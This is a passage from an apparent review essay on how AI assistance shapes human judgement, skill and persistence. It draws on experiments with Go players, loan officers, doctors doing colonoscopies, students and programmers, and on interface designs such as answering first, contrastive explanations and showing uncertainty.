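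The board game Go is a more encouraging example. Computer programs overtook the best human players in 2016, and professionals have since been able to study with such programs, though they compete without them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the moves the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, players made significantly better decisions and more often made moves that nobody had made before. These new moves also became associated with better decisions.

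This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. A player could also score well by memorising the program's favourite openings without understanding them. She would still keep those moves, though, and would benefit from them if they are better than the traditional ones.

The rise in new moves does not necessarily contradict Messeri and Crockett's worry that AI will narrow what scientists study. The researchers counted a move as new if it had not appeared in earlier games, so players who all study the same program could make more new moves and still become more like one another.

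Go players had to work out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such knowledge directly. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and looked for ones that went beyond what people already knew. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to show how well this would work in general, but the result suggests that even experts can learn unfamiliar ideas from an AI when someone selects good examples.

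### Learning, persuasion and habit

A loan officer who is still too harsh on self-employed applicants when the model is down could have changed in at least three ways. She may have seen so many high risk scores for self-employed people that she now believes they default more often. She may have been persuaded by the reasons in the AI's draft reports. Or she may hold neither belief and just be used to rejecting these applicants quickly.

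The bank could find out whether she learned a false pattern, was persuaded, or formed a habit by asking her how often self-employed borrowers default, asking for her reasons, and seeing whether she decides differently when she slows down. Repayment figures would correct a false pattern and good counterarguments might undo persuasion, but she would need to change her routine to break a habit.

In the tissue experiments, people seem mostly to have learned a pattern, because the bias spread to evenly split pictures. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may have needed time to go back to examining the pictures carefully, which would be closer to a habit. The effect in the writing experiments looks more like persuasion, though writing itself seems to have mattered as well as the arguments. None of these experiments gave people enough time with the AI to form much of a habit.

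The studies also didn't follow people for long. Vicente and Matute tested for inherited bias within minutes, and Jakesch and colleagues gave their survey in the same session as the writing task. The two later writing experiments tested only for short-term effects, although the second measured opinions weeks beforehand. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown whether their effect lasts. The Go study covers several years, but professionals could keep studying with the programs between games, so it doesn't show what would last without the programs.

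The loan officer is in a similar position, since the model will probably be working again tomorrow. For her, it may matter more whether anything corrects her in the meantime. A Go player who picks up a bad move from a program will lose games with it, but an officer who wrongly rejects a self-employed applicant will never find out that he would have repaid the loan.

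## Effects on skill and persistence

A loan officer who accepts the model's estimates because checking them takes more effort than it is worth may be making a sensible choice about today's files, but it could leave her worse at assessing loans next year. Unlike the inherited biases in the tissue experiments, this decline can happen without her learning anything from the model, simply because she stops assessing loans herself.

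Her skill and persistence could decline for three reasons. She gets less practice at reading files. She also gets less feedback on her own errors, because when a borrower defaults after she copied the model's figure, she learns that the model was wrong but not how she would have judged the case. And she may come to expect an assessment to take two minutes, so an hour alone with a file feels unreasonably hard.

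These losses can compound. Suppose, as before, that the model errs on 5% of applications, each missed error costs 200, and a check costs the officer 5. Checking breaks even if she catches half of the errors, because 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5. If lack of practice lowers the share she catches from 60% to 45%, a check is worth only 4.50. She would do better to stop checking, but then she gets no practice. Alternatively, she may still catch 60%, which makes a check worth 6, but find the work so tiresome that a check now costs her 7. She stops then too, though she could still do the job. Training would restore her skill in the first case, but in the second she needs a reason to make the effort.

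### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether even brief AI help affects what people do without it. The three randomized experiments recruited 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people could use a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". It was then removed without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

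The second experiment repeated this with some improvements. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test, with five questions in the first phase and three in the second. The table shows what people did in the final phase, when nobody had the chatbot. (The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two figures.)

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
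|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Fractions, second experiment | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. Up to about 23% of the remaining AI users may therefore have been people who would have failed the test without AI. If those people solved none of the final problems, the other AI users must have solved 74%, and the gap between the groups disappears. If they solved a fifth, the others solved 68%, which leaves a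 gap of about five points.

In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude based on a short test given before the chatbot appeared, and they excluded similar shares of both groups. They gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the chatbot did. With these changes, the gap in solved problems was six points (p = 0.02), or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. The rise in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

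### Missed practice or less motivation?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But someone who can't see how to start a problem gains nothing by typing a random fraction, so she may skip it for lack of skill. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, so the practice that the AI users missed could explain most of the results for fractions.

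Missed practice is a poor explanation of the reading results, because adults learn little about reading from five questions. The former AI users skipped about 20 of their 255 final questions, while the others skipped two or three of 249. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. The former AI users who skipped questions seem to have stopped trying or got used to clicking through quickly.

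The former AI users also had little reason to keep trying, because they earned the same whether or not they did. A loan officer who answers for her decisions might carry on. Paying people for right answers in the final phase would help show whether the former AI users couldn't do the work or just didn't want to.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so unaided work feels harder than it did before. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to discover what they can do. The experiments didn't measure how hard the problems felt or how well people knew their own abilities, so both ideas remain untested.

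The losses were concentrated among people who asked the chatbot for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly used it this way. This group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI.

People chose how to use the chatbot, however, so the comparison may reflect existing differences between them. The 37 people who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the people without AI. Both groups had done the same work unaided, so those 37 were probably better at fractions to begin with. People who asked for answers may likewise have been worse at fractions. Scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly between these groups, but the test had only three problems, each as simple as 5/6 − 1/3, and might not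 have detected a difference in skill.

### Programmers learning something new

Missed practice matters most when people haven't yet learned a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers as they learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several operations at once, which none of them had used before. The engineers completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Half of them had an AI assistant for the coding tasks.

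The engineers with AI learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for the others. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks, though news reports describe it as scoring 17% lower. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI users took a median of about 19.5 minutes over the tasks compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

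The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Engineers who learn with AI may therefore be the least prepared to catch its mistakes, which is awkward for employers who expect them to.

How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter here too. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But again, the engineers chose how to use it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) shows how misleading such patterns can be. It relates people's understanding of their code to how they had worked with an AI coding agent, allowing for differences in background ability. People who automatically accepted the agent's changes understood less than those who reviewed each file. But people who sent more exploratory prompts also understood less than those who sent technical ones.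 Exploring should help people learn, so a more likely explanation is that people who were already confused needed to explore more.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. After that, doctors did colonoscopies with or without the system, depending on the date.

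Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

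Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and they did only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for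 age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

The results on days when the AI was on add to these doubts. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% without AI but less than the original 28.4%. About half of the six-point fall therefore remained even with the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would explain this, since it would affect every examination, but chance could explain it too. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered.

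In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have redirected their skill rather than lost it. With an AI watching for growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Consistent with this, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost identical before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But the figures might be the same if the doctors had become careless about small growths. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

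### What happened after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after a period when they had AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

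| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland the odds were 31% lower, which is outside that range, so a loss of that size seems unlikely in Norway.

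Both studies may still be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would make it more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors may have been missing mainly very small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas held steady. If so, the Norwegian study might not have detected the same problem.

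The result is less reassuring for the less experienced doctors. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and one would expect trainees to improve in that time. Their score did not change after adjusting for differences between patients, which could mean that the AI did no harm or that it kept them from improving as they otherwise would have. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have shown which explanation was right.

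### Help that replaces the work and help that doesn't

Researchers can test whether the kind of help matters by assigning people a kind instead of letting them choose. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with high school students learning mathematics. Dolan reports that students given a chatbot that would solve practice problems for them scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam that followed. Others had a version that probed what they knew and helped to fill the gaps without giving answers, and they did no worse in the exam than students without AI.

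More help from AI doesn't always do more harm. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at the beginning and end of the session. In between, some could accept a small penalty to get help from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct position of either one object or three. Those who could get three positions did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI. Those who could get only one did slightly worse, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08).

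The more generous help may have had opposite effects on stronger and weaker solvers, which the average would hide. Among people who started in the top half for performance, those with this help later placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for those without AI. In the bottom half, those with the help placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. The stronger solvers tended to ask for help less often and later, so they may have used the AI to get past an obstacle, while the weaker solvers may have used it to avoid the puzzle.

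A second puzzle experiment varied the penalty for using help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) awarded one point for each solved puzzle and deducted 0.1 points from some people and 0.18 from others for each revealed position. People with the lower penalty asked for help about twice as often. From the first phase to the last, they improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with the higher penalty and 1.95 for people without help. This order fits the idea that help displaces practice, but with 124 people the evidence is weak. The lower-penalty group was just as accurate as the others at the end and fell behind only in speed.

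People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. How often they asked did not predict improvement, once the researchers allowed for starting ability and independent effort. If working alone first caused the improvement, a loan officer could look at the model's score on every file and keep her skill, provided she worked on the file first. But people who were learning to solve the puzzles also had less reason to ask early, so the time they spent alone may be partly a result of learning. An experiment could test this by making some people wait before they can ask.

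In the same study, people's scores with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A bank that judges its officers by their work with the model could therefore miss a decline in their unaided skill until the system fails.

### Skills and basic abilities

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone less able to think. Cash and colleagues argue that basic abilities, such as working memory, are more resilient than skills. Their main evidence comes from research on brain training, which finds that people who practise a memory exercise get better at it, but seldom at other tasks. If extra practice hardly improves basic abilities, they may not decline much when people practise less.

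This expectation is reasonable, but the argument for it is indirect. A course of exercises adds a little mental work to lives that already contain plenty, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when people give up much of that work for years. Cash and colleagues themselves point out that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, could have a similar effect.

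*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-debated study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, seems to point to a deeper change. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Each group of 18 kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it. The researchers reported that chatbot users had the weakest connectivity, meaning coordinated activity between parts of the brain, and were worst at quoting their own essays. The differences did not fully disappear when participants gave up the chatbot.

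In a comment on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also object to the analysis of the brain recordings, which involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives even if the groups were identical. Kosmyna and colleagues said they had corrected for this, but their description is too vague to check. Their paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

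Even if the measurements are right, Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation during the task rather than reduced ability. The people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all outside help builds up a mental debt. People who took paragraphs from a chatbot may have been unable to quote them because they never composed them, which would not show that their memory had got worse.

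## Designing the interface and the order of work

A bank can keep its risk model and still change what the loan officer sees and when she sees it. The right change depends on what went wrong. If she skipped the file to save effort, making it quicker to check or offering her a bonus may help. Those changes probably won't help if the score shifted her estimate of the risk or her cutoff for approving a loan. The bank would then have to change when the score appears, how the screen presents it, or whether she sees it.

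Experiments with such changes have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice. The changes helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. One reason may be that a design aimed at one cause can easily miss another.

### Making people think before they see the answer

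Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think about the case. Hospitals have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was wrong a quarter of the time.

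In one version, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
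|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing (three versions combined) | 57% | 27% |

With a forcing design, people followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time instead of 64%, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Judging from the figures, they did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. They also found the system more complex. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

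The three versions should work in different ways. With a compulsory wait, people save no time by not thinking, which would help those who skip it to save effort. Answering first gives people a view of their own to compare with the AI's. The button does neither for someone who clicks it immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found no significant differences between the three, so their experiment can't show which of these effects mattered. On 60 files a day, a 30-second wait for each would add half an hour to the officer's work, unless she read during it.

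### When answering first helps

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger test of answering first. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. Some trainees chose before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their choice, while others saw the recommendation first.

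When the recommendation was bad, trainees who had answered first got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who had not. Answering first also cut the share who adopted the bad plan and its reason in full from 46.8% to 25.8%. When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%). Trainees who answered first and still ended up wrong were almost as confident as those who ended up wrong without answering first.

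Half of the advice was bad, far more than a bank would tolerate. On these averages, answering first gains 16.2 points on bad advice and loses 1 point on good advice, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is bad. But the margin of error allows for a loss of roughly 12 points on good advice, which would raise the threshold to about 43%. If the 6% threshold is right and applies to loans, a bank whose model errs on 11% of applications from people with unusual jobs and 1% of the rest should ask for a first estimate only on applications from people with unusual jobs.

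Having people answer before they see the AI's opinion looks less attractive when the AI is better than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also added about a minute and a half per case among doctors who followed the instructions.

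The order of work also affected the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's supposedly independent list then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases that Everett and colleagues checked. When the AI had not seen any answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so a bank that collects the officer's estimate should not show it to the model.

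Answering first could also keep people from using the AI's output to decide what to ask, a drawback that neither experiment measured. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw the score before they talked, and may have asked better questions because of it. An officer could get the benefits of both approaches by recording a rough estimate, looking at the score, and then deciding what else to investigate.

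### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments showed that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes an error quick to spot. At the bank, the screen could show each fact the model used beside its source document, such as an income of 2,400 a month next to the payslip. She would notice an outdated figure at a glance, but not a mistake in how the model weighs income.

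Another option is to split the decision into steps and show the AI's answer to each. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that this made advice easier to verify and helped people who considered the steps carefully. But people who made a mistake at one step sometimes then rejected good final advice. An officer who misreads a payslip might likewise decide that the model is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support and found that the best one depends on the task. On their logic problems, people got 72.5% right with an explanation written by an AI, 55.5% with one written by an expert, 48.5% with the AI's answer alone, and 47.0% with the AI's answer and the probability it gave each option.

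On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no significant difference between the answer alone, a written explanation, a heat map of the picture and the probabilities. People who saw the probabilities had the highest average accuracy, at 60.5%. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. With only 20 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. No single form of support was best for both tasks, so a bank should test an explanation on its own loan files, even if it worked well elsewhere.

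### Contrasts, questions and hints

An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation then covered only the difference between the two, that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including points that applied equally to resistance training.

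People who saw the contrasts became better at choosing exercises on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate when deciding with the AI. The software predicted the common mistake from earlier participants' choices, so people didn't have to answer first. When they did answer first, and the explanation compared the AI's choice with their own, they learned about as much but felt less competent and less in control. Buçinca and colleagues tested only short-term learning.

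This could help a loan officer who wrongly thinks that self-employed people are bad risks. The screen might show that many officers would put this applicant's risk at 40%, but that the model's estimate is 20% because his income has been steady for six years. If the model is wrong, though, the same format could lead her to abandon a correct estimate.

Questions leave more of the reasoning to the user. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Some people first answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, and others answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none.

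People who had considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who had answered the "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a bank that chose between the two by surveying its staff might pick the worse one.

A hint directs attention without giving an answer, for example by suggesting that the officer compare the last two payslips. The best evidence for hints comes from teaching. In the school mathematics experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, only the chatbot that solved the problems lowered exam scores. It is less clear whether hints improve professional judgements. They give the officer no number to copy or be pulled towards, but they could still narrow her search to whatever they mention.

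### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI systems help people test their own ideas by showing evidence for and against each option, instead of recommending an answer and then defending it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for skin cancer. The user considers a possible diagnosis and sees which image features support it and which count against it.

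One way to measure such evidence is by how much each fact should change the odds. In the earlier example, 10% of the bank's applicants default (odds of 1 to 9), and missed payments triple those odds. Suppose a long time in the same job halves them. If the two facts are independent, an applicant with both has odds of 1.5 to 9, or a risk of about 14%. A conventional system would show only the 14%, while an evidence-based one would show that the missed payments triple the odds and the long employment halves them, and leave the officer to combine these effects with what she knows.

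*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence like this than with a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less and rejected slightly more good advice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing evidence takes more effort, so the approach suits important decisions made by experts with time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for organisations that make decisions at scale, such as a bank handling thousands of small loans.

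A more recent experiment with doctors is less encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of experts had already rated every possible choice.

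| What the AI showed | Physicians' choices that the panel rated best |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

A single recommendation was significantly better than options to avoid. Its lead over options to consider and over no AI could be due to chance. Some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing options with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do.

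Sivaraman and colleagues stress that always following the recommendation would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time, so physicians who saw it must have overcome a lot of poor advice. They seem to have done so partly by choosing a treatment similar to the recommended one, such as the same fluids with different drugs. But physicians got 47.1% right without the AI, so ignoring it completely would also have beaten 31.8%. The experiment is also only a partial test of Miller's proposal, because the lists ranked treatments by predicted risk of death rather than listing the evidence for and against each one.

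Listing options can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested this without AI in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. In one scenario, 402 American doctors were about to prescribe an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert listed one drug, 30.5% of the doctors switched, compared with 56.4% when it listed two or more, although the drugs were much alike and the patient was the same. Someone choosing at random would also switch more often as the list grew, but three or four alternatives had no more effect than two.

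A bank that offers its loan officers only "approve" and "reject" may get different decisions from one that adds "approve a smaller loan" and "approve with a guarantor". The extra options could counteract excessive caution, but they could also lead to more lending than the bank intends.

### Showing uncertainty or declining to answer

Some systems display how confident the AI is in each answer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), this helped people follow the AI when it was right and reject its advice when it was wrong, while visual explanations made no significant difference. But in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, some of the people who saw suggestions at once were also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only an explanation. A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and it may be just as high for the model's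 estimate of an applicant whose employer closed last week.

An AI can also withhold its answer, which leaves the officer nothing to copy. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised on every decision. Others learned that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions they saw the message "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

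Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, the share who switched to the AI's recommendation on those last two decisions rose from 38.2% with the constant adviser to 53.3% with the selective one. Among everyone else, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of comparing advice with their own judgement, so less advice makes them more receptive.

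Another possible reason is that confident people lost patience with the constant AI when it suggested changing a sound decision. Where the selective AI gave no advice, the constant one recommended a second good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The selective AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment shows how people react when advice is withheld, but not whether a model can identify when to withhold it. At a bank, an experienced officer might welcome fewer scores, but a new one might have to judge the hardest files without a score.

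### Choosing a design for the loan officer

In the earlier example, the officer would put an applicant's risk at 30%, but sees the model's estimate of 50% and rejects the applicant because the bank's limit is 35%.

If she copied the score to avoid reading the file, showing the relevant documents beside the score would make it easier to check. Asking for her estimate first would also help, because copying saves little effort once she has done the work. But she could type in any number to get to the score, so the bank would need to compare her first estimates with later repayments or reward her for their accuracy. If she copied the score because she trusts it too much, it would be more useful to show her its error rate on similar applications and to give no score for applications the model handles badly.

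If she averaged the two figures to get 40%, that may have been sensible, but the model could be counted twice. If she sees the score first, it may pull her own estimate from 30% to 40%. If she or the bank then averages that with the model's 50%, the result is 45%, which gives the model three-quarters of the weight instead of half. Recording her 30% before she sees the score avoids this. The bank could then combine the two figures itself, using weights based on her past errors and the model's.

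Rules like this can do better than leaving people to combine the answers. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, a rule that accepted the AI's answer when the AI was clearly confident, and otherwise kept the person's, would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. The researchers calculated this from answers they had already collected, so the rule may not do as well on new puzzles.

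Neither remedy helps if she lowered her cutoff. She can record 30%, stand by it after seeing the 50% score, and still reject the applicant because the score has made 30% feel too risky. Answering first gave her an estimate to defend, but she never wrote down how much risk she would accept, so that can still shift. The experiments on answering first would have missed this change because they scored answers against a key and didn't measure how people weighed one aim against another.

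To keep the cutoff from shifting, the bank could ask her to record a decision as well as an estimate before she sees the score. If she recorded "30%, approve" before seeing the score and "30%, reject" after, the file would show that she had changed her decision without changing her estimate, and having to explain that might make her reconsider. The screen could also show the 35% limit next to the score, to remind her that the bank has already decided how much risk to accept. More simply, the bank could apply the limit itself and ask her only for the estimate.

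None of these experiments tested whether such measures keep a cutoff steady. Applying the limit automatically also has a drawback, because an officer who wants to reject the applicant can raise her estimate to 36%. The bank's lending policy would then look consistent but rest on less honest estimates.

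## Testing, monitoring and regulating a deployment

A bank that buys a risk model usually learns from the vendor how accurate the model is, but it can't tell from that figure how accurate its loan officers will be when they use the model. The officers may override good estimates, accept bad ones or change how much risk they tolerate, so the bank has to test the officers and the model together.

### The model's accuracy and the team's

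*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of the tasks had very different results.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

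People would have done better on the review task by accepting every answer the AI gave, but on the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either could alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The bank presumably wants the model because it predicts default better than the officers do, so officers using the model may do worse than the model alone.

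The comparison is strict because luck has often raised the better of two measured scores. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis, found a similar pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the research, and its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't include a test of the AI alone.

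The agents may have missed papers or copied figures wrongly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are probably a better guide to a credit score. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the later one Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. They treat this as an idea to test in new experiments, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways too.

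### A trial before launch

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes testing a tool first on members of the public in a laboratory, then on the professionals who will use it, and finally by monitoring it once it is in use. Many studies stop at the first stage. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

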